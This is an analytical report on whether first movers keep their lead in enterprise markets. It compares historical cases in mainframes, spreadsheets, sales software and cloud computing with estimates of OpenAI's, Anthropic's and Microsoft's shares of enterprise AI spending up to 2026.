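Enterprise AI belongs with personal computers in Suarez and Lanzolla's table, among products whose market and technology both change quickly. Large companies expected their spending on language models to grow by about 66% in a year, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

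Fast growth can erode a lead even if no customer ever leaves. Suppose a pioneer starts with the whole market and keeps all of that business, but wins only a fraction s of new spending. If the market grows at a yearly rate g, the pioneer's share after t years is

s + (1 − s) ÷ (1 + g)^t.

With s at 30%, the results are as follows.

| Yearly growth of the market | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
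|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 88% | 83% |
| 66% | 72% | 55% | 45% |
| 100% | 65% | 48% | 39% |

Switching costs alone can preserve a lead for years when a market grows slowly, but when it grows quickly the pioneer also has to keep winning new spending. In the 66% row, the pioneer wins 30% of new spending and loses more than half of the market in three years, even though its sales double. If it won 70% at the same growth rate, it would still have about 77% of the market after three years. How much it wins will depend on whether its latest models are the best available and on its computing power, distribution and access to customers.

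The first mover's share of new work should therefore rise and fall as new models are released, unless its own models stay ahead. Established firms should be strong competitors even when they enter a market late. Lieberman and Montgomery note that strategists often advise such firms to let others open a fundamentally new market, then enter just before it grows rapidly, because established firms already have the sales staff and distribution to expand quickly.

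## Earlier cases in mainframes, office software, sales software and the cloud

IBM's entry into computers is a well-known example of an established firm overtaking a pioneer, although IBM hadn't planned to let a rival go first. Similar contests followed in spreadsheets, sales software and cloud computing. The useful questions in each case are who sold first, who already had the customers, and why buyers stayed with a supplier or left.

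### How IBM overtook UNIVAC

Remington Rand, an office-equipment company, entered the computer business in 1950 by buying the start-up that was building the UNIVAC. The UNIVAC was the first American computer designed for business and administrative work, and the US Census Bureau accepted the first one in March 1951. According to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Catches Up*, losing the Census Bureau's business prompted IBM to design its own computer, the 701, in a year.

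IBM began delivering the 701 in 1953, but it built only 19 and sold seven to aircraft manufacturers. It succeeded commercially with the smaller 650, which it delivered from December 1954 and rented for less than $4,000 a month. IBM had forecast sales of 50 but produced nearly 2,000. By 1955 it dominated the market that Remington Rand had opened.

The 650 suited companies that already used punched-card machines, which sorted and added up data stored as holes in cards. IBM had long dominated the market for these machines. A report from the rival computer maker RCA (1961) put Remington Rand's share at the end of the Second World War at no more than about 10%. So Remington Rand was an incumbent supplier as well as the first mover, but it supplied far fewer companies than IBM.

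The first UNIVACs couldn't read punched cards. A company with millions of cards had to copy the data onto magnetic tape by hand, until Remington Rand began to sell a converter. IBM's 650 could work with cards, and according to the website History of Computer Communications it served customers who "did not want to make the big jump" from cards to a large computer. Jefferson Standard, an insurer that had used IBM equipment since 1921, had a card-based 650 in its actuarial department. Its representative told a Society of Actuaries meeting that the company had approached data processing "very slowly and carefully".

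IBM also promoted the idea of "data processing", which covered both computers and punched cards. *Chromium Plated Tabulator* recounts that customers' punched-card staff embraced the idea. A company could therefore put its first computer in an existing department, under people who already dealt with IBM. Yates's *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry* describes a similar continuity among insurers. The change was slow, and IBM's computer sales overtook its tabulator sales only in 1961, according to *How the Modernized “Grand Bargain” at IBM Helped Launch the Digital Age*.

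IBM had advantages besides its customers. Its 701 could add numbers nearly 12 times as fast as the UNIVAC. *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971* (1980), a history used in the government's antitrust case against IBM, lists short-term leases and customer support among the ways the computer market grew. A short lease works like the short trials in Schmalensee's model, because the customer can return a machine that disappoints.

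Remington Rand also made poor use of its existing customers. *UNIVAC, What Happened?* (Pickering, 2012) says that the company's sales force apparently didn't believe in computers and had no vision of moving punched-card customers to them. Ten years after Remington Rand bought the start-up, RCA still found three separate groups in the UNIVAC division that sometimes worked against their own interests.

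It is hard to say how much each of these factors contributed. *The Sperry Rand Corporation*, a post on the blog Abort Retry Fail, estimates that IBM held about 71% of the American mainframe market in the era of its 1401 computer, which followed the 650. Remington Rand's successor, Sperry Rand, held about 10%, close to Remington Rand's old share of the punched-card market. This would be expected if each company's customers had followed it into computers, but it could also be a coincidence.

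### Loyalty among federal buyers

In surveys of private companies in the 1970s, about 90% of IBM's mainframe customers bought from IBM again, compared with 60% to 80% of other vendors' customers. Greenstein (1990) examined the reasons for this loyalty in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, by studying the mainframes that US federal offices acquired between 1972 and 1983.

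Federal offices mostly used these computers for the same tasks as private companies, but were much less loyal to IBM than those companies were. Among offices with systems from only one vendor, 84% of Honeywell's customers chose the same vendor again, compared with 73% of Univac's, 60% of Burroughs', 56% of IBM's and 46% of Control Data's, though the Control Data figure is based on fewer than 30 purchases. Another 21% of IBM's customers switched to Burroughs.

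Many people blamed politics for IBM's low figure. Jack Brooks, an influential congressman who wanted more competition in federal computer purchases, sponsored the 1965 law that governed them. Officials widely believed that his committee delayed orders for IBM machines whenever it could.

Greenstein tested a technical explanation. Many offices had bought IBM's 1400 series in the early 1960s, and programs written for it didn't run directly on IBM's later 360 and 370 machines. IBM offered a program that made a 360 imitate a 1400, but government auditors advised against relying on it. An office with a 1400 therefore had to redo much of its work even if it stayed with IBM, while an office with a 360 could keep its programs when it moved to a 370.

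The statistical model gives each of the five largest vendors a score, u, for each purchase. The score depends on what the office already has from that vendor and on other features of the purchase, such as the size of the system and whether the buyer is part of the Air Force. The chance that the office chooses vendor 1 is

e^u₁ ÷ (e^u₁ + e^u₂ + e^u₃ + e^u₄ + e^u₅),

where e is about 2.718. In the main sample of 559 purchases, having a vendor's system on site added 2.84 to that vendor's score. If the vendor was IBM, the model subtracted 3.31, then added back 2.36 if the office had a 360 or 370.

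If an office would otherwise be equally likely to choose any of the five vendors, the estimates imply the following chances, ignoring the age and size of the installed systems.

| System on site | Change in the vendor's score | Chance of choosing that vendor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% |
| From a vendor other than IBM | 2.84 | 81% |
| IBM 360 or 370 | 2.84 − 3.31 + 2.36 = 1.89 | 62% |
| Older IBM machine only | 2.84 − 3.31 = −0.47 | 14% |

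IBM had a large advantage when an office already had a 360 or 370, but none when it had an older IBM machine. The estimate of 2.36 has a standard error of 0.36, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Greenstein concludes that offices with a 360 or 370 returned to IBM about as often as other vendors' customers returned to theirs. IBM still trails in the table's figures, and politics may explain part of the gap.

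The size of an office's existing investment mattered much less than whether it had any compatible system. This fits one-time switching costs, such as learning an operating system, better than costs that rise with every extra machine.

Greenstein acknowledges that the model can't measure lock-in directly. An office may return to a vendor because leaving is expensive, or because the vendor suits it in ways the data don't record. An office's need for the particular strengths of IBM's newer machines might also explain some of the effect of having a 360 or 370. The data also don't show whether a purchase replaced an old system, expanded it or served a new programme. The sample covers only offices that had systems from at most one vendor and went on to buy another mainframe, so it leaves out those that postponed the purchase or bought a smaller kind of computer.

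Even so, comparing the two groups of IBM customers is useful because both had dealt with the same company. If brand trust or a good relationship with IBM's sales staff had been enough to keep customers, owners of the older machines should have stayed too. A later article, *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors* (Greenstein, 1995), is more cautious about how widely the result applies. It concludes that mainframes had many features associated with lock-in, and that lock-in decided several well-documented purchases, but that its importance across a wide set of cases is unclear.

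### Whether bids should count conversion costs

If a federal office with IBM machines received a lower bid from Honeywell, the government had to decide whether to count the cost of converting the office's programs as part of Honeywell's bid. The General Services Administration (GSA), which supervised large federal computer purchases, gave these costs little weight for most of the 1970s, and agencies complained about unnecessary switching. In 1980 government auditors examined six purchases and concluded that counting conversion costs would have changed the winner in two. The GSA then adopted a policy of estimating the costs and usually adding them to bids for incompatible machines.

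Contrary to the auditors' assumption, Cabral and Greenstein (1990) show in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* that large conversion costs don't necessarily mean the government should count them, because vendors will change their bids when the rule changes. An incumbent can charge more if it knows that the buyer will add a penalty to every rival's price.

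Suppose vendor A can supply a system for 100 and vendor B can supply an equally good one for 110. Switching an office between vendors costs 20. If the government ignores that cost, A wins every contract by bidding just under 110, and each office that used B's machines pays another 20 to convert. If the government counts the cost, every office stays with its current vendor. A can then charge its own customers almost 130, because the government adds 20 to B's lowest bid of 110. B can likewise charge its own customers almost 120.

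| Share of offices that start with B | Average cost if conversion is ignored | Average cost if conversion is counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 112 | 129 |
| 50% | 120 | 125 |
| 90% | 128 | 121 |

The government saves money here by ignoring conversion costs, unless more than two-thirds of the offices start with the higher-cost vendor. Under this policy, some offices will switch when staying would have been better for them, so their complaints can be justified even if the government as a whole saves money.

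The government can pay less by counting part of the conversion cost than by ignoring it or counting it in full. In one of Cabral and Greenstein's illustrations, conversion costs vary between offices and half of the offices start with the higher-cost vendor. The best rule in that case is to count 21.5% of the conversion cost. By their formula, the government would then pay about 10% less than if it ignored conversion costs, and 22% less than if it counted them in full.

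The model has only two vendors, which know each other's costs and sell identical computers. It also doesn't show which policy was right in the 1970s. Ignoring conversion costs made sense if the main incumbents, IBM and Univac, had lower costs than their challengers, but the official debate never covered whether they did.

A private company that wants a better price from its AI supplier would find the rule hard to copy. The incumbent will lower its bid only if it believes the customer would choose a slightly cheaper rival and pay to convert. The federal government could make this threat credible because a separate agency picked the winner. A company that makes its own choice will be tempted to stay with the incumbent once the bids are in.

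### When customers stopped buying more mainframes

From the late 1980s, mainframe makers faced a threat from client/server systems, in which desktop computers share data and programs over a network with one or more larger machines. These systems used cheap microprocessors and were expected to be easier to use than mainframes.

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1994), in *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing*, compared how more than 10,000 American sites invested in mainframes in 1984–86 and in 1989–91. The share of sites that made a lasting increase in mainframe capacity fell from 33% to 25%. A recession explains only part of this fall, since spending on computing kept growing. Few sites had moved important work to client/server systems by 1991, so most of the sites that held back were waiting for client/server technology to mature. Bresnahan and Greenstein estimate that American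 sites undertook over 1,400 fewer mainframe projects as a result. Rival mainframe makers had not simply taken IBM's customers, since switches between IBM-compatible mainframes and other kinds were rare in both periods.

The study also tested whether ties to a vendor held customers back. If they did, sites that used a lot of software from their hardware vendor should have kept expanding their mainframes. It found little sign of this, except perhaps with communications software. If anything, those sites were more inclined to wait, though the evidence is weak.

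The type of work a site did was a better predictor of its mainframe purchases. Sites that mainly did scientific calculations cut back on mainframes, while those with large shared databases kept buying. A site whose share of scientific software was 50 percentage points higher than another's would have bought about 6 fewer units of computing power, when the average expanding site added a little over 8. Bresnahan and Greenstein argue that this was because companies with complex systems had to reorganise their own work before they could leave the mainframe, which cost more than breaking with a vendor.

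This helped IBM for a while. The customers that stayed were those that valued mainframes most, so mainframe makers could still charge them a premium as the number of buyers shrank. The data stop in 1991, early in the transition. Customers with strong ties to IBM may also have been waiting for IBM to sell smaller systems, in which case the test would understate the lock-in.

The federal study, which found that compatibility mattered a great deal, looked at which mainframe an office bought, while the later one looked at whether a site wanted more mainframes at all, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Compatibility can protect a supplier much more from direct rivals than from a new kind of product. *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) describes the usual route as indirect entry, in which a new kind of computer first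 serves new users and challenges the established kind only later. Its suppliers can build up customers and software before they have to persuade anyone to leave a mainframe.

IBM was well placed to sell the new products too, and its 1981 personal computer was a great success at first. But IBM lost control of that market to makers of compatible machines and Microsoft, which supplied the operating system. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) points out that dominant firms often fail to dominate the next technological era despite having strong reasons to try.

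### Spreadsheets changed leaders with the computer

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979 for the Apple II. It sold about 700,000 copies and gave many businesses their first reason to buy a personal computer. Its developer was a start-up, so no buyer chose it because of an existing contract.

Lotus 1-2-3 appeared in January 1983. It was faster than VisiCalc, could draw charts, and made full use of the memory in the new IBM PC. Lotus, another start-up, sold $53 million worth of software in its first year and about three times as much in 1984. Meanwhile, VisiCalc's developer and publisher were suing each other. In 1985 Lotus bought the developer and stopped selling VisiCalc.

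VisiCalc's users had switching costs, since they had built spreadsheets and learned its commands. But a company replacing Apple computers with IBM PCs had to buy new software anyway, much like a federal office with an old IBM 1400. Many other companies were buying their first personal computers and had nothing to convert.

Lotus later had far more customers to protect, and many had written small programs that ran only with its commands. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chris Kemerer studied spreadsheet prices from 1987 to 1992 and found that products with the Lotus menus cost 46% more on average than those without, after allowing for other features. This is good evidence that buyers valued compatibility with what they already knew.

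Lotus still lost the market. Microsoft had released Excel for Apple's Macintosh in 1985 and for Windows in 1987, and Windows became popular after 1990. Lotus had prioritised OS/2, a rival operating system, and did not release a Windows version of its spreadsheet until 1991. By the late 1990s Excel had about 90% of the market.

Microsoft made it easier to switch from Lotus, because Excel could open Lotus files and included help for people who knew the Lotus commands. Microsoft also bundled Excel with its word processor, and PC makers already installed its operating systems. But the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who compared magazine reviews of the two programs, argue that Excel won mainly because it was better. The timing suggests that quality and distribution both mattered. Microsoft had supplied the PC's operating system since 1981, but its earlier spreadsheet, Multiplan,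 never displaced Lotus.

### Siebel lost new sales before it lost its customers

Siebel Systems, founded in 1993, sold software that large companies used to track customers and sales. Brock Control Systems and others had sold such software in the 1980s, but by 2002 Siebel had about 45% of the market. Its customers installed the software on their own computers and often spent months adapting it, which made it expensive to replace.

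Salesforce, founded in 1999, rented out software similar to Siebel's over the internet. It initially charged about $50 a month for each user, so a sales manager could try it with a small team without paying a large licence fee or going through a long installation. Many of its early customers were small companies that had never owned Siebel's software, so switching costs did not protect Siebel in that part of the market.

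The usual story is that Salesforce defeated Siebel, but the revenue figures show that this was only part of it.

| | Siebel | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $2.05 billion | $22 million |
| 2004 | $1.34 billion | $176 million |
| Change | −$710 million | +$154 million |

Salesforce's gains would explain only 22% of Siebel's decline even if every dollar had come from Siebel. The comparison is inexact because Salesforce's financial years ended a month later than Siebel's. It also somewhat understates Salesforce's effect, because Siebel counted most of a licence fee at the time of sale, whereas Salesforce counted its subscriptions month by month. But much of Siebel's decline must have had other causes, such as the fall in technology spending after 2000, disappointing installations and competition from the business software company SAP.

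Siebel's sales of new licences fell by more than half over the same period, while existing customers kept paying for maintenance. This happens when switching costs keep existing customers in place but a supplier stops winning new business. Siebel also struggled to sell software as an internet service. It started Sales.com in 1999, soon closed it, and tried again with IBM in 2003.

Oracle agreed to buy Siebel for $5.85 billion in 2005. Gartner ranked Salesforce first in customer-management software for 2012, with 14% of the market, narrowly ahead of SAP and Oracle. Salesforce took 13 years to reach first place, although others had copied its way of selling software much earlier. Oracle and SAP already had many of the same large companies as customers, which probably slowed its rise.

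### Amazon kept its lead in the cloud

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. Microsoft's competing service, Azure, became generally available only in 2010. Amazon was then known mainly as an online shop, while Microsoft already sold operating systems, databases and office software to most large companies. Microsoft has not overtaken Amazon, so having existing customers does not always decide such contests.

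Gartner's estimates of worldwide spending on rented computing infrastructure show that it had gained considerably on Amazon by 2024, but hadn't caught up.

| | Share in 2018 | Share in 2024 | Share of the market's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8% | 37.7% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 15.5% | 23.9% | 26% |
| All others | 36.7% | 38.4% | 39% |

The market grew from $32.4 billion to $171.8 billion in those six years, and Amazon's sales quadrupled even as its share fell by ten percentage points. Amazon's early start had given it time to build data centres and a wide range of services. Many of its first customers were start-ups with no older systems to move, so Microsoft's existing contracts gave it little advantage with them.

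Large companies had more reasons to choose Microsoft's cloud, Azure. They could often use licences they already owned to run Microsoft's programs there, and their staff knew the products. In July 2025, after a long investigation of the cloud market, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft's licensing terms harmed competition by making some of its software more expensive to run on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Amazon and Microsoft each received between 30% and 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure.

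The CMA also found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. It blamed technical differences between the clouds, which force customers to rework their programs, and the fees providers charge for moving data out. Customer satisfaction may explain part of the low switching rate, but not all of it, given these obstacles. The CMA didn't find that discounts for committed spending harmed competition.

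If switching is about as rare elsewhere, very little of Microsoft's gain can have come from customers who left Amazon, because a rate of 1% a year would move at most 6% of customers over six years. Microsoft must have grown mainly by winning new customers and more work from customers that also used Amazon. Switching costs therefore protected Amazon's existing business, while Microsoft's existing relationships helped it win a larger share of the growth.

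### The pattern across the four cases

| Case | First mover | Who already had the customers | What made buyers stay | What made buyers leave | Did the first mover keep its lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | Remington Rand | IBM, through punched cards | Compatible machines and programs | No compatible upgrade, then smaller computers | No |
| Spreadsheets | VisiCalc | Nobody at first, later Lotus | Files, commands and small programs | New computers and operating systems, better products | No |
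| Sales software | Brock and others in the 1980s | Siebel by 2000 | Costly, customised installations | Simpler rented software, disappointing installations | No |
| Cloud computing | Amazon | Microsoft, through other software | Rework, data fees and licensing terms | Few left, but much new work went elsewhere | Yes, with a smaller share |

Existing customers helped IBM and Microsoft most when the new product worked with what those customers already had. That compatibility kept many of them from switching suppliers. Established suppliers were most vulnerable when customers had to rebuild their systems anyway, or when most of the growth came from buyers who had no existing systems to convert. Amazon's long lead in the cloud shows that an outsider can win and keep such buyers, but Amazon also had a four-year head start on Microsoft's full service.

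These four cases are a hand-picked sample of famous contests, and people write more about leaders that fall than about those that stay ahead. The cases help show how leads survive or disappear, but three losses among four pioneers are weak evidence of how often pioneers lose. The studies of dozens of product categories by Golder and Tellis and their critics are a better guide to that rate.

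## Which providers have won enterprise AI contracts since 2022

Generative AI is a test of the claim that first movers win enterprise contracts. OpenAI was the first mover in general-purpose chatbots, and in 2023 it received about half of companies' spending on language model access. By late 2026 it was still one of the two largest suppliers, but Anthropic had passed it on several measures. Estimates of Anthropic's lead vary widely, and some still put OpenAI ahead.

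### Who leads on each measure

Two of the most quoted estimates come from investors with a stake in the result. One is *2026* (2026), the latest annual report on company AI spending from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. The other is a survey by a16z, which has invested in OpenAI.

Ramp, the corporate card company, counts the businesses that pay each supplier, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives its results for October. Okta, which manages employees' logins, counts accounts at more than 20,000 organisations. The technology news site VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly use to build AI agents, and *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports the answers.

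| Source | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Share of company spending on model access | 31% | 55% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Share of large companies' spending on models | About 56% | – |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of businesses that paid the supplier that month | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Share of 162 companies naming it as their main agent platform | 33% | 11% |

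Okta found that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in company accounts in March 2026 and in monthly users in April, though it doesn't publish percentages for the two labs. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reports that Anthropic also passed OpenAI in Ramp's data in April, with 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%. The two datasets are separate, so their agreement on the timing is fairly good evidence that Anthropic took the lead that spring among the customers they cover.

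Menlo has the longest series. Willison (2024) quotes its figures for 2023 and 2024, and heise's *Changing of the guard* gives those for mid-2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | – | – | 20% | 21% | 9% |

Small changes in this table mean little, because Menlo has changed what it counts. Menlo Ventures (2025) put total company spending on generative AI in 2024 at $11.5 billion, while the 2026 report, which counts only spending on deployment, puts it at $8.5 billion. But Anthropic's rise from 12% to 55% is too large to dismiss as a change of method. In the packaged goods markets of the 1986 study, the second brand typically got 71% of the pioneer's share, whereas Menlo's latest figures put Anthropic's share at 177% of OpenAI's.

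OpenAI's sales grew even as it lost its lead. Menlo estimates that deployment spending rose 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. If spending on model access grew at the same rate, the amount going to OpenAI grew about sixfold and the amount going to Anthropic more than sevenfold. OpenAI would then have received about 32% of the increase and Anthropic 58%.

### Why the estimates differ

Menlo's December 2025 report put OpenAI's share of spending on model access at 27%, while a16z's January 2026 survey put its share of spending on models at about 56%. The two were published within two months of each other, so timing explains little of the gap.

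The choice of which customers to survey probably explains more. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding start-ups, while Menlo's mid-2025 figures, according to heise, covered both larger American companies and well-funded AI start-ups. A start-up that sells a coding tool buys model access for all its users, so a few such firms can spend more than many ordinary companies. Anthropic is also strongest in coding.

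The treatment of cloud companies may matter too. Wang and colleagues counted OpenAI's models whether a company got them directly or through a cloud provider. Menlo's 2025 estimate of the whole market excluded revenue from model serving by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If its estimates of each lab's share also excluded this revenue, they missed companies that used OpenAI's models through Microsoft or Claude through Amazon.

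Each investor found that the company it had backed was in the lead. This is a reason to be cautious about both figures, though both may be accurate for the customers they cover.

Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp counts any payment for an AI product during the month, so a single subscription counts as much as a contract worth millions. A payment also doesn't show that anyone used the product. The sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses, but Kitson (2026) notes in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that many are technology firms and that large companies using other payment systems are missing. OpenAI told Axios that its big deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card".

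The objection is reasonable, although OpenAI has an interest in making it. In October 2026, for example, Uber began giving OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent to more than 30,000 staff after a pilot with 1,000 (Constantin, 2026, *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent*). Ramp would count that contract as one business at most.

Ramp's monthly changes may also be unreliable. Kitson puts Anthropic's share for May at 41% and OpenAI's at 39%, both almost seven points higher than the April figures in Axios. Two rivals rarely gain that much in the same month, so Ramp may have changed its sample or method.

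VentureBeat's survey is the main recent evidence in OpenAI's favour. Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent platform, 69% called it their main one, compared with 38% of the 45 that used Anthropic's. A company can pay Anthropic for one good tool and still build most of its own systems around OpenAI. The survey covered only 162 companies, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

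### How a few heavy users shape the spending figures

Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. The top 1% of spenders pay a median of $10,200 per employee per month for AI, while the median firm pays $16.32. The median firm in the top 1% therefore spends about as much as 625 typical firms of the same size.

To see how this affects market shares, suppose one company in a hundred accounts for 80% of spending and prefers Anthropic, while the other 99 prefer OpenAI.

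| | Total spending | Paid to Anthropic | Paid to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heavy user | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| 99 other companies | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All companies | 100 | 62 | 38 |

Anthropic gets 62% of the money, although 99 of the 100 companies spend more with OpenAI. If the heavy user, the one company that spends more with Anthropic, reversed its split, Anthropic's share would fall to 30%.

Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report about the company's confidential share filing. *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* (Kanchwala) reports that Microsoft cut its planned $1 billion of yearly spending on Anthropic's technology by a third. At Meta, the number of Claude Code users fell from about 60,000 to 30,000. Claude Code is Anthropic's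 coding agent.

In Menlo's survey, the average company spent about 2.5 times as much on AI as it had planned, but the median company spent only 1.2 times as much, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026).

Kharazian describes the heaviest spenders as largely venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Engineers can test a model themselves, so they are the buyers least likely to rely on a provider's reputation, and their preference for Anthropic is weak evidence of how a cautious insurer chooses.

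Counting each business once gives a better idea of the typical customer. On that measure the two labs are only about four points apart, although Ramp's sample still leans towards technology firms.

### Who wins in applications

Companies buying finished applications often choose different suppliers from companies buying model access. In the a16z survey, Microsoft 365 Copilot led in workplace chat, though ChatGPT had narrowed the gap considerably. Microsoft already supplied most of the surveyed companies, but it had not been the first to enter the chatbot market.

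Menlo's figures for applications divide sharply by type of work.

| Type of work | Yearly spending on AI applications | Who has most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | AI-native companies, 96% |
| IT support and operations | $1.6 billion | Older software firms, 91% |
| Human resources | $0.9 billion | Older software firms, 68% |
| Data science | – | Older software firms, 88% |

SaaStr credits the 91% to ServiceNow and the 68% to Workday, but Menlo gives both figures for older software firms as a group. Those firms' IT and HR sales come to only about $2.1 billion, less than 3% of the $77.3 billion that companies spend on AI applications.

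Coding agents made by the labs themselves took $24 billion of the $34 billion, so start-ups gained less than the coding figure suggests. Much of the money that older suppliers lost went to companies that were already famous by 2026.

It also seems to contradict the a16z survey, in which GitHub Copilot still led among large companies in January, but both can be true because a coding assistant with a fixed monthly price can be the most widely installed product and still earn far less than an agent billed per task. If older firms have 4% of the coding market, they share about $1.4 billion.

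GitHub Copilot was the first mover in coding assistants, and Okta attributes Copilot's initial lead among developers and IT departments to that early start. Its owner, Microsoft, also had contracts with most large companies. Copilot kept many of those customers but won little of the spending that followed, which suggests that an early start is not enough.

Microsoft looks much stronger in Okta's data, where Anthropic, the largest AI-native supplier, had fewer than half as many company accounts as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users. But Okta tracks access to whole products, so someone who signs in only to read email may count as a Microsoft 365 user. The comparison is therefore a better measure of Microsoft's installed base than of Copilot use.

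Older software firms also do well when customers pay for AI from their existing software budgets. SaaStr reports that new budgets supplied 55% of the growth in AI spending, while existing software budgets supplied only 22%. Of those 22 percentage points, 13 went to older firms that turned their own licences into AI products and nine went to AI-native companies.

The supplier named on a contract may pay an AI lab for the model. Copilot at first ran only on OpenAI's models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a report by The Information that customers complained in 2025 about Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint, and that a Microsoft executive persuaded the chief executive to pay Anthropic for models. Copilot now sends different tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. When an insurer renews Copilot because it trusts Microsoft, some of the money can therefore go to Anthropic,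 even if the insurer never considered Anthropic as a supplier.

### Whether easy checking explains the split

Menlo argues that AI spending concentrates where agents can act, learn a workflow and produce results people can verify. By the same reasoning, new companies should do best where results are easiest to verify, because buyers there rely less on a supplier's reputation.

Coding fits this well, but the other categories fit less well.

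| Type of work | Are results easy to check? | Can an outside tool easily reach the data? | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mostly, by running tests | Yes, code is stored as ordinary files | AI-native companies |
| Customer support | Partly, from solved cases and complaints | Partly | AI-native start-ups such as Sierra and Decagon |
| Data science | Often, by repeating the calculation | Less easily, since the data sit in a supplier's database | Older software firms |
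| IT support | Often, since the fault is fixed or it isn't | Less easily, since requests sit in a supplier's system | Older software firms |
| Human resources | Seldom | Less easily, and the files are confidential | Older software firms |

Access to data fits the pattern of older firms' strength better than difficulty of checking does. If difficulty of checking protected these firms, they should be strongest in human resources and weaker in IT support, but Menlo found that their share was 68% in HR and 91% in IT. An IT assistant has to read and update requests already stored in software such as ServiceNow's, and the company that runs that software can build the assistant into it. GitHub stores a great deal of code, but a rival tool can work on a copy.

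The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and five kinds of work are too few to settle the question. Who chooses the product may also matter, since developers often pick their own tools, while an HR department usually buys one system for everybody. Ease of checking probably helps explain why companies spend so much on coding agents, but it doesn't explain why older firms keep their IT business.

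### Amgen's move towards ChatGPT

The drug maker Amgen tested Microsoft's Copilot with 300 people before giving 20,000 employees access, in what Microsoft described as a "top-down approach". Amgen's *From the Office to the Lab* (2024) confirms the number and predicts that such tools will soon be everywhere. Microsoft promoted the deal in three case studies.

Thirteen months after Amgen announced its Copilot purchase, its employees were using ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Is Wowing Office Workers, Posing a Problem for Microsoft* (2025), the company expanded its use of ChatGPT after the product improved and staff said it helped them with research and summarising scientific documents. Sean Bruich, a senior vice-president at Amgen, said OpenAI had made its product "fun to use".

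Amgen did not simply replace Copilot with ChatGPT. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot is "pretty important" but customers still prefer ChatGPT* reports that Bruich still considered Copilot important, especially alongside Outlook and Teams. The 20,000 employees with access to Copilot in 2024 may not have used it much.

Amgen's experience suggests that an existing contract is not enough to keep a customer. It is weaker evidence against a first-mover advantage, because the supplier that gained was the first mover. Employees had been able to try both products and preferred the one their employer had not chosen first. Copilot still ran on OpenAI's models at the time, so they were comparing products built on similar technology.

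One company can't show how common this is, and both Microsoft and journalists had reasons to pick a striking example, but a survey from June 2026 suggests that Amgen isn't unique. In *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*, Webster (2026) reports that Copilot led among Americans who used AI at work, but that the ranking changed completely when workers could choose. Copilot's lead therefore depended more on employers' decisions than on users' preferences. Users' ability to change those decisions depends on somebody senior listening to them, as happened at Amgen.

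### Chinese models in American companies

Many American companies use models from Chinese developers, so caution does not decide every purchase. A joint report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were adopting Chinese open models. The committees said this was because the models are cheap, customers can adapt them, and they perform almost as well as leading American systems.

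The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

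A buyer can end up with a Chinese model without choosing one. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that Anysphere disclosed only after releasing its Composer 2 model that it had built it on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A customer vetting Anysphere's Cursor could have missed this unless they asked where the model came from.

Spending figures understate this use. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Menlo puts open models at 19% of the tokens companies use but only 4% of their spending on models. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports Menlo's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would come to about 4% of the bill. Chinese models account for 89% of spending on open models, with Kimi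 alone at 61%. Qwen has just 3%, although Airbnb relies on it heavily. One would expect such a low share if many companies run Qwen themselves.

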